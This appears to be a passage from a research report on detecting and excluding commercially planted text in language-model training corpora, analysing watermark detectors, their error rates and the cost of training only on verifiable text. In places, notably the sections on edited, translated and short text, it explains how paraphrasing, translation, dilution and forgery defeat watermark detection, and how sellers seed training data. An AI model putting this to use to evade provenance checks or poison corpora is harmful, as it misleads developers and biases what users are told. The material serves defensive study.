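With γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so reaching z = 4 takes about 75. In the ideal case, the exact chance of 75 or more is about 6 in 100,000. That means about 185,000 false alarms in a crawl of 3 billion pages, few enough that a developer could easily discard them all. The normal approximation gives about 3 in 100,000, or 95,000 pages, which is too low for so short a passage.

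The method also missed few watermarked passages in its first tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small model, using the same threshold and a green list containing half the vocabulary.

### From the ideal to working systems

The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which is often untrue of web pages. Under a given key, "boots" after "hiking" is either always green or always red. A product page that repeats a green phrase dozens of times can therefore look machine-written even if a person wrote it all. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, or making the green and red lists depend on several earlier tokens.

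Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text takes the second approach and replaces the green bonus with a tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. A secret key and the last four tokens give every candidate token a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. The model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, and the program pairs them off. The higher scorer in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the final winner becomes the next token. A detector with the key averages the scores over the text. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

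Google compared ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, found no significant difference, and began watermarking the chatbot's text. According to the paper, the watermark is weaker when one next word is nearly certain, because the tournament then has few alternatives to choose from, and this tends to happen more often with more advanced models. The watermark would therefore be faint in a table of bicycle specifications and should be stronger in an enthusiastic article about the same bicycle.

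Other companies followed when the marking rules of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text that the company applies worldwide, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists many older models as well. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) sets out a more cautious, phased start. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI was to begin marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, but that customers who reach its models through their own software have to opt in. This leaves a large gap in detecting seeded text, because an agency that generates thousands of articles probably uses its own software and has no reason to opt in.

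Old crawls, including those that Ai2 used, are mostly out of reach too, because they date from before Anthropic or OpenAI had begun marking.

The published error rates are also far from the ideal. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false alarms. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 30 million pages in a crawl of 3 billion. A stricter threshold would avoid most of these false alarms but miss more of the marked pages.

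### Edited, translated and short text

If somebody changes a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detection rate falls from about 80% to 17%. The drop can be this steep because a token's score can depend on the tokens before it. SynthID-Text used the previous four in its published tests, so one changed token could spoil five scores. If a quarter of the tokens are changed at random, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the scores remain intact.

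Full paraphrase weakens detection more. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested open-source versions of SynthID-Text, the green-list method and a variant with a fixed green list. They paraphrased passages that the detectors had initially caught. The detectors then missed 58 of the 59 SynthID paraphrases and all 141 from the other two methods. The test was small, and the detectors had missed at least 70% of the marked passages before paraphrasing, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Tamim and Khan also cite WaterPark, a larger 2025 study in which moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, detection rates for all ten methods in that study were below 30%.

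Paraphrasing can also cause watermark detectors to wrongly flag human-written text. In Tamim and Khan's test, the SynthID set-up flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that a model had paraphrased without adding a watermark. The other two methods flagged none of 237.

Translation weakens marks in much the same way. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which tested models that generate text in a different order from most chatbots, found that translating marked English into Chinese and back reduced detection, although detection partly recovered with longer texts. Translation can also add a mark. Anthropic points out that a translation by Claude carries one because Claude chooses every word. So a hiker's honest Spanish review can enter the crawl with a mark if Claude translated it, while an advertisement Claude wrote may enter without one if it was translated by a program that adds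 no watermark.

The formula shows why length matters. The table gives the number of green tokens a passage needs to reach z = 4 when γ is 0.25.

| Tokens | Green by chance | Green needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 305 | 30.5% |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 1,373 | 27.5% |

An edited article whose share of green tokens has dropped to 31% would be detected at 1,000 tokens but not at 200. A planted comment of about 50 tokens would need twice as many green tokens as expected by chance to be detected. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, exempts very short text from watermarking. It requires marks on free text longer than 200 tokens, but says they may be less reliable in such text than in very long text.

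Mixed authorship dilutes a watermark, which makes it harder to detect. Suppose a marked passage of 200 tokens, half of them green, scores z = 8.2 on its own. If it sits in a page with 800 unmarked tokens, the whole page scores only 3.7 and passes as unmarked. The developer can score each passage separately, but every additional test raises the chance of falsely flagging an unmarked page. If a model has only proofread a person's article, the mark can exist only in the few words the model changed.

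Developers who use a model to rewrite web pages for training would need to run the watermark detector before the rewriting step, because rewriting tends to destroy any existing watermark and may add a new one to the whole corpus.

### Who holds the keys

Anthropic's key can help estimate whether Claude had a part in a text, but not whether Gemini or a person wrote it. A developer who wants to find marked text from any company's model needs a detector from every company, and each detector adds false alarms. If six detectors each flag 1% of unmarked pages and their errors are independent, together they would flag nearly 6%, or about 176 million pages in a crawl of 3 billion.

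Companies have good reason to keep watermark keys private. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey of security threats, warns that attackers can remove watermarks and also forge them on human text. If developers dropped every watermarked page, a seller could try to get a rival's honest reviews discarded by republishing them with a forged watermark.

The EU code lets companies restrict their detectors for free text to verified experts with a legitimate need. Its examples include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies, but not companies assembling a training corpus. Ai2 might qualify as a research institution, which the code entitles to unlimited free checks. A commercial laboratory would have a weaker case, and might not want to send its whole corpus to a competitor. Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview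 to the kinds of organisation the code lists and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Google opened its detector, which covers marks from four companies, to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it bars bulk queries.

Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the text that indicates which detector to use. With such a signal, a developer could skip most of the separate checks. Until then, a company can scan its own crawl with its own key using little compute, because detection doesn't require running the model. Google could look for Gemini's text and Anthropic for Claude's, but neither would detect the other's.

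Without a key, it is hard to tell even whether a model watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find out for Claude Fable 5.1, whose text Anthropic says is watermarked. The test asked the model thousands of times to write a number and then choose one of four words. A watermark should bias the choice depending on the digits just before it. Ten versions of a published test detected nothing. A redesigned one found a bias in Fable and none in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. A developer has far less to work with, because a web page is a single sample from an unknown model.

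Watermark detection is more likely to miss text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the person who runs the model also controls the program that would add the mark. The European Commission lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among the code's signatories, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three Chinese developers of open-weight models. The legal duty applies to providers in the EU market whether or not they sign the code. It would not apply to a Chinese agency that runs a Chinese model on its own computers to write for Chinese websites.

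### Detectors that need no key

Some AI-text detectors, such as Pangram, look for habits of phrasing instead of a watermark. In principle, they suit a crawl better than watermark detectors because they need no key and can flag text from open-weight models. Dathathri and colleagues describe the performance of such detectors as inconsistent. They do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. They also depend on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve, so their makers must keep retraining them. In June 2026, the EU code's drafters judged that methods for detecting AI text without a mark were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

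In corpus filtering, the bias against non-native speakers matters more than the average error, because a filter that removed a much larger share of the English written in Lagos or Manila would change what the model learns about those places.

### Machine-written or planted?

Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote a text, not that a seller planted it. A small bootmaker may ask a model to tidy up a care guide, and a patient may ask one to translate an account of a drug's side effects. Sellers can also hire people to write for them, and a sponsored article by a freelance journalist or a paid review that somebody typed on a phone contains no watermark.

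Suppose that sellers planted 10 of every 10,000 pages, and that machines wrote 8 of those 10 along with 30% of the honest pages. These shares are invented, but they favor the filter. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 3,005 pages, of which 8 were planted. Dropping all of them would remove 80% of the seeded text and 30% of the honest text. If machines wrote only 10% of the honest pages, the detector would still flag about 125 honest pages for each planted one.

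Once sellers knew about the filter, honest text would probably make up a growing share of what it removed. An agency whose text was excluded because of a watermark could switch to an unmarked model for almost nothing, but a hobby blogger who used a chatbot to correct grammar would not know there was a problem.

A watermark can still serve as one piece of evidence among several. If a page praises an unknown brand and comes from an account created last week, a watermark slightly strengthens the case for inspecting the page more closely. The developer should give a watermark much less weight on a page that doesn't promote anything.

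### Pooling the pages of one campaign

Detection becomes more useful when a developer already suspects that certain texts belong together, because texts too short to test one at a time can provide strong evidence as a group. Suppose 40 comments about the same liver tablet appear on old pages in one month. Each has 50 tokens, of which 16 are green. One such comment scores z = 1.1, which is almost no evidence of a watermark. Together, the comments have 640 green tokens out of 2,000, which gives z = 7.2.

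The developer has to choose the group on other grounds, such as timing or shared accounts, before looking at the scores, because the 40 comments with the highest share of green tokens out of billions would have a high z-score by chance. The developer should also count the brand name and other repeated phrases only once. Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on a real campaign.

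A high pooled score would show that one company's model probably helped write the comments, which supports the suspicion of automation. It would not show that one agency ordered them. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so two rival agencies using Claude would leave the same mark. A company could in principle give each business customer a separate key, but that would make every user's text traceable, including a whistleblower's.

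Logs are another way to trace a text to its source. The EU code allows companies to log what their models generate, so that they can later check whether a text came from them. The logs may contain only the output, and companies must limit how long they keep them. A match would therefore confirm that a model produced an article, but might not reveal for whom.

### Tracing marked text in a trained model

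A watermark can also help after training, because a model that learns from marked text picks up some of the watermark's bias. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues call this effect radioactivity and report that they could identify with high confidence whether someone had fine-tuned a model on another model's marked output. Without a watermark, this was difficult in realistic conditions.

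In a later version of the test, the tester feeds the marked text to the suspect model and records the model's most likely next token at each position. The tester then uses the key to count how many of these predictions are green. A model that never saw marked text should pick green tokens at about the rate γ. The tester leaves out phrases that have already occurred in the passage, since the model may be copying them.

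The test can be very sensitive. With 100,000 predictions and γ = 0.25, chance gives 25,000 green predictions, and 25,548 are enough for z = 4. A shift of about half a percentage point would therefore count as strong evidence, but an equally small bias from another cause could implicate a model that had not trained on the text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) identifies one such cause. If the mark was not applied token by token, a model that merely writes like the one that produced the text will also prefer green tokens. A careful tester would run the same test on a similar model known not to have trained on the text.

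*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that the trace a watermark leaves in a model depends on the strength of the watermark, the size of the model and the share of watermarked text in its training data. The share is the main obstacle to detecting seeded text, because even a large seeding campaign is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, whereas watermarked text can make up much of a fine-tuning set.

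A seller's articles would also usually carry the watermark of the chatbot that wrote them. Finding that watermark in a trained model would show only that the model's developer had used some of the chatbot's text, most of it probably honest. To trace one set of documents, someone has to watermark that set with a separate key.

Researchers could watermark the documents in the proposed experiment with invented brands. Using a private key for each group of documents would help them learn whether the text had affected a model, even if the model never mentioned the brands. Publishers can also watermark human-written articles by having a model rephrase them, although some authors would object to the rewriting. A GEO agency could do the same with its clients' articles. If the trace proved strong enough, the agency could test models with public parameters and offer clients evidence that its text had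 reached the training data.

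## What it costs to leave out text that cannot be verified

Most web pages have neither a credential nor a watermark that a developer can check. The strictest defence is to leave out all text whose author or publisher nobody can confirm by signature, contract or other record. The NSA and its partners come close to this when they advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data to avoid using it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

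The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. They ask companies that build general-purpose models only to filter out bad data as well as they can, and concede that prescribing a method is still impractical. A water company that trains a small model on its own sensor readings could follow the strict advice without giving up useful data. But if it starts from a model that someone else trained on web text, it may inherit whatever sellers planted in that text.

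A developer that trains language models from scratch would lose most of its text if it left out what it could not verify. If Ai2 had left Common Crawl out of Olmo 3's training mix, it would have lost nearly 79% of the tokens and kept 1.27 trillion. If it had also left out the academic PDFs that its own crawler collected, it would have kept 462 billion tokens, or 8% of the original mix, and nearly nine-tenths of those would have been program code.

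### Models trained on open text

Nobody appears to have published a test of a model trained only on verified text. The nearest experiments use public-domain text, which has no copyright, and openly licensed text, which its owners let anyone copy, change and share. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) draws on 30 sources of such text, including research papers, court opinions, patents, old books and program code. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.84 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. To fill a training run of 1 trillion tokens, the team repeated many of the better sources six times and used only a quarter of the patents.

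The resulting model, Comma v0.1-1T, has 7 billion parameters. The table compares it with five models of the same size that other developers trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text.

| Model | Average of 11 tests | Average without the two coding tests | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| OpenLLaMA | 54.5 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| MPT | 54.3 | 59.7 | 77.6 |
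| StableLM | 54.0 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| LLaMA | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 48.6 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

Comma has the highest average only because it writes code well. Without the coding tests, four of the five other models score about a point higher. Comma is furthest behind on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking HellaSwag scores to coverage of personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little text of these kinds, such as blog posts comparing hiking boots.

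These models differ in more than their data, so the researchers also ran a controlled test, training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on Comma's text averaged 40.8, while the one trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7. Models trained on three earlier open corpora scored between 36.2 and 37.6.

The gap was wider in a longer test. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora. In their results, updated in 2026, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection of web pages, averaged 57% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 50% for the model trained on Comma's text and 47% for the one trained on the English part of Common Corpus, another open collection. This difference of seven to ten percentage points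 is the best available estimate of how much lower a small model scores when it is trained on open text.

In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a larger dataset that covers more languages, with about 2 trillion tokens of government records, scanned books and newspapers, scientific papers, code and a few websites. Their model with 1.2 billion parameters almost matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a multilingual grammar test (79.7% against 79.9%). It did worse on two tests of everyday reasoning, scoring 52.6% and 54.1% against Gemma's 59.4% and 59.3%. Guessing would score 50% on both.

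Leaving out unverifiable text would probably hurt a leading commercial model more. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that Common Corpus is only big enough for small models, and note that recent large ones trained on 14 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. Reaching 36 trillion with Common Corpus alone would mean repeating it 18 times. Kandpal and colleagues extended Comma's training to 2 trillion tokens, and its average test score was 57.4, between Llama 2's 55.8 and DeepSeekLLM's 58.8. But that run went through some sources up to 16 times, and they expect diminishing returns from that much repetition. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same tests, though part of that lead must come from better methods.

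### Leaving out sites that refuse crawlers

Another experiment suggests that developers can exclude a good deal of text with almost no loss in model performance. A site that allowed Common Crawl in 2019 may block crawlers now, but its old pages remain in the archive. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each version, filtered and unfiltered.

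The model trained without the excluded sites averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, against 42.5% for the model trained with them. The two were about equal, since the first model's lead came entirely from one test and it was 0.3 points behind on the other nine. Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6%.

The losses were in narrower areas, with the model trained without the excluded sites doing worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements people had written to mislead language models. The second weakness is a little worrying in a defence against planted claims. Medical knowledge suffered too. The team continued training a model, which had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, on another 100 billion, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score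 on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%.

Developers can also respect opt-outs at a much larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older crawls and still had 15 trillion tokens, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters. But nearly all of that text comes from unverified publishers.

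The opt-out study also understates the harm of strict exclusion because copies of much of the excluded material remained in the corpus. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word run with a New York Times article. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. Fan and colleagues think such copies help explain why removing news sites did so little harm. A developer who rejected all unverifiable text would lose many of these copies too.

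### Permission and identity

Licences and opt-outs are poor substitutes for verification because they only concern permission to use the text. A bicycle maker can put an open licence on its advertisements for free, and it benefits when people copy them. Sellers who want to reach language models also don't block crawlers. If 1% of a corpus is seeded and honest sites holding 8% of the text opt out, the seeded share rises to about 1.09%.

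Open corpora also contain a lot of text by unidentified people. About 30% of Comma's training tokens came from sites where the public can post or edit, including Stack Exchange (13.5%), Wikimedia's projects (8.6%) and discussions on GitHub (6.1%). An answer someone was paid to post on Stack Exchange could enter this corpus legally, and the model would be trained on it six times.

A licence mark may not be genuine. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. They rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts, because they could not rely on the licence information. Langlais and colleagues used both. On a web page, a Creative Commons mark may apply to only one photograph. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of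 openly licensed German text, notes that pages found by searching for such marks "may be open but not verifiable".

Text can also come from a known source without being openly licensed, as New York Times articles do. A developer who could pay for contracts could therefore verify more text than the Common Pile contains. But a developer who insisted on knowing every author would have to discard much of the Common Pile.

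### What the models would not learn

Leaving out text that cannot be verified probably reduces coverage of recent events. News makes up 0.038% of Comma's training tokens, or about 63 million tokens before repetition. About half of the reliably dated text in the Common Pile was written in 2020 or later, but its sources are mostly institutional, so a bicycle that went on sale last spring might appear only in a patent.

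Smaller languages would lose more from strict exclusion. The Common Pile is mainly English, and only nine languages in Common Corpus have at least 10 billion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues could train on 1,811 languages because they used web crawls. Even for German, which has large public archives, *The German Commons* collected only 154 billion tokens, less than 3% of the size of Olmo 3's mix. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate a language that has little text online. The languages that strict exclusion would harm most are therefore also the ones that most need protection.

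The loss of niche expertise is harder to measure. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped. They see this as an advantage because their corpus adds material that web crawls miss, but the low overlap also means that it can't replace those crawls. A retired mechanic's notes on one model of gearbox are probably on a personal site or a forum, with no licence and perhaps no author's name.

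The benchmarks in these studies also don't test knowledge that comes from candid complaints and anonymous testimony, such as which boots leak after a month or what patients say about a drug's side effects. A model could lose all of this knowledge and still get the same scores.

### Companies and their critics

Excluding unverifiable text could make a model more favourable to companies, because companies produce many verifiable documents. A patent application or an annual report has a known author, but that author has an interest in the product. Patents make up 36% of the filtered Common Pile by size, although Kandpal and colleagues reduced them to 4% of the training mix. Common Corpus includes more than 23 billion tokens of financial documents.

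Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 web pages discuss one dehumidifier. The maker and its agency wrote 100 of them. Customers wrote the other 900, of which 360 describe faults. A developer keeps only signed pages. The maker has signed 90 of its 100, but only 2% of the customers have signed theirs.

| | All pages | Signed pages only |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the company or its agency | 100 | 90 |
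| Written by customers | 900 | 18 |
| Company's share | 10% | 83% |
| Share that describes faults | 36% | 7% |

The filter has removed 10% of the company's pages and 98% of its customers' pages. If models reflect the balance of text on a subject, as Churina and colleagues' experiments with competing claims suggest, this model would describe the dehumidifier much more favorably than the public does.

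Some criticism of products would survive the exclusion, because lawsuits and official recalls usually leave public records and a developer could license tests from consumer organisations. Serious dangers would therefore be better covered than ordinary disappointments, such as a noisy fan. Verification also helps a developer recognise what a company says about itself. Limiting each company's statements about its own products would correct much of the imbalance, but the developer would have to adopt that limit as well as the exclusion.

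### Who can afford verified text

Advice to leave out text that cannot be verified affects small developers most, because a large company can hire reviewers and buy licences instead. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

Even much lower prices would exclude most developers. At one cent for every 1,000 tokens, about the length of an article, the 4.51 trillion tokens of web text in Olmo 3's mix would cost $45 million. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model cost about $2 million, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour. The text would therefore cost more than 20 times as much as the computing, whereas sellers of commercial seeding would supply their articles for free.

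Small developers can download open corpora for free. Langlais and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model in 23,040 processor hours, which would cost about $46,000 at the same rental price. A university could therefore afford to follow the strict rule, but its model could answer few questions about current products or hobbies. A richer competitor could license text from forums and newspapers.

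Checking publishers is far cheaper than paying them. By the earlier estimate, one person could grade the 68,000 or so largest sites in less than three years. Several small developers, or a public body, could share the expense and the resulting list, though sharing the list might show sellers where to publish. The owners of small sites would still be at a disadvantage, because nobody would review most of those sites.

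### Comparing the controls

Less drastic controls leave far more text in the corpus. The table compares five, with shares that refer to web text only.

| Control | Text lost | Seeding stopped | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop readers' comments | Some text on 3.4% of pages (measured); about 1% of all text (estimated) | Most planted comments, but no articles (estimated) | Readers who correct or dispute a page |
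| Give unknown domains a weight of 0.1 | 31% (estimated) | 81% in the earlier example (estimated) | New and small sites |
| Hold new pages for three months | 3% (estimated) | Posts that moderators remove, but few articles on sellers' own accounts (estimated) | Users who need recent facts; volunteer moderators |
| Allow only reviewed sites from the largest 0.2% | At least 58% (estimated) | Everything on other sites, but little on approved platforms (estimated) | Small publishers, small languages, developers who pay reviewers |
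| Accept signed text only | Over 99% (estimated) | Nearly everything now, less once agencies sign (estimated) | Almost every author and user |

The only measured figure is the share of pages with comments. The 1% estimate assumes comments make up about 30% of the text on those pages. The estimates for unknown domains and the allow-list use the earlier figures for the share of DCLM's text that comes from its largest sites. Sites outside the largest 2% hold 34.9% of the text, and giving them all a weight of 0.1 would remove nine-tenths of that share. The estimate for the delay assumes a corpus of 104 equal crawls loses the last three.

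Dropping comments and delaying new pages are worth the text they leave out, although neither does much about seeding in articles. Marking down unknown domains removes more seeding for each lost page than an allow-list does, at least until sellers move to better-known sites. An allow-list or a signature rule seems to exclude too much text to use on a whole corpus.

A strict rule is more practical near the end of pretraining, when many developers switch to a smaller selection of good text. Kandpal and colleagues used about 38 billion tokens for this stage, less than 4% of the total. A developer could limit that stage to verified sources and still train on the open web beforehand. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would weaken preferences the model had already learned from planted text.

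Exclusion can also strengthen the effect of any seeded text that remains. The NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data so that it outnumbers poisoned examples, but a developer who discards most of the web removes much of its clean data. If the same 1,000 planted documents survived in 462 billion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion, their share of the corpus would be nearly 13 times as large. Experiments have not settled whether the effect of seeding depends on that share.

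### Synthetic text as a replacement

A developer could try to fill the gap with synthetic text, which a model writes for training. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a 211-billion-token corpus that combines permissively licensed and other low-risk sources with synthetic material, including exercises in mathematics, coding and reasoning. In Nezhurina and colleagues' comparison, training on it produced a score of 56%, compared with 57% for FineWeb-Edu and 50% for Comma.

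Most of that recovery came from two tests where practice with questions and instructions helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 64% to 59%. Synthetic exercises seem to be better at teaching a model to answer questions than at replacing what people write about their lives.

Synthetic text with a complete record of its model, prompt and date would easily pass a provenance check. But the model that wrote it may have learned from planted pages. If those pages biased it toward one brand of dehumidifier, it can write thousands of well-documented paragraphs with the same bias. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of planted claims survived a simple rewrite. Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text because it is unclear who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

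A developer could avoid that inheritance by using a generator trained only on verified text, but the generator would have the same gaps as its sources. It can't supply the fact that a boot leaks if those sources never mention it. Synthetic text is safer where a program can check the result, as in arithmetic or code, or where it restates a trusted record. Langlais and colleagues included simple sentences in about 300 languages, made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. These sentences add facts in languages with little other text, but volunteers edit Wikidata, so somebody still has to check the entries.

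### An experiment to measure the price

The missing experiment would start from one large crawl and record whether anyone can verify each page's publisher. Researchers would then train identical models for the same number of tokens on four corpora:

- the full crawl, after normal filtering;
- only the verified pages;
- a random sample of the full crawl, as large as the verified part;
- the verified pages plus enough synthetic text to match the full crawl.

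Comparing the full crawl with the random sample would show the harm from having less text, and comparing the random sample with the verified pages would show the harm from losing particular kinds of text. None of the existing studies separates this second harm from differences in size, licensing and filtering.

The tests would have to cover what general benchmarks miss, such as events from each month, questions in small languages, hobby knowledge and known product faults. Researchers would need about 9,800 questions in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between models that answer about half the questions correctly. Asking every model the same questions would reduce that number. The test that Fan and colleagues built from New York Times articles had 1,000 questions, so the drop from 28.9% to 27.5% that they found when they removed opted-out sites could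 easily be due to chance.

A small version of the experiment, with three models trained on each corpus, would cost only about $51,000 at $2 per processor-hour. This assumes that each run matches those of Nezhurina and colleagues on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²¹ calculations, or roughly 2,100 hours on one modern processor. But results from small models may not hold for larger ones. *MixtureVitae* ranked eighth of nine corpora with models of 130 million parameters and fourth with models of 1.7 billion, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes.

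For the largest models, developers could use Fan and colleagues' method, which takes less compute. They would take a model trained on verified text and continue its training in separate runs, each adding back one kind of excluded text, such as forums, pages in small languages or recent news. The gain in scores from each run would measure how much performance the model loses when that kind of text is left out.

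The researchers could test for commercial bias by adding invented brands, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and giving each the same number of signed advertisements and unsigned customer complaints. If the model trained on verified pages recommended these brands more often than the model trained on the random sample, excluding unverified pages would have increased the bias it was meant to prevent.
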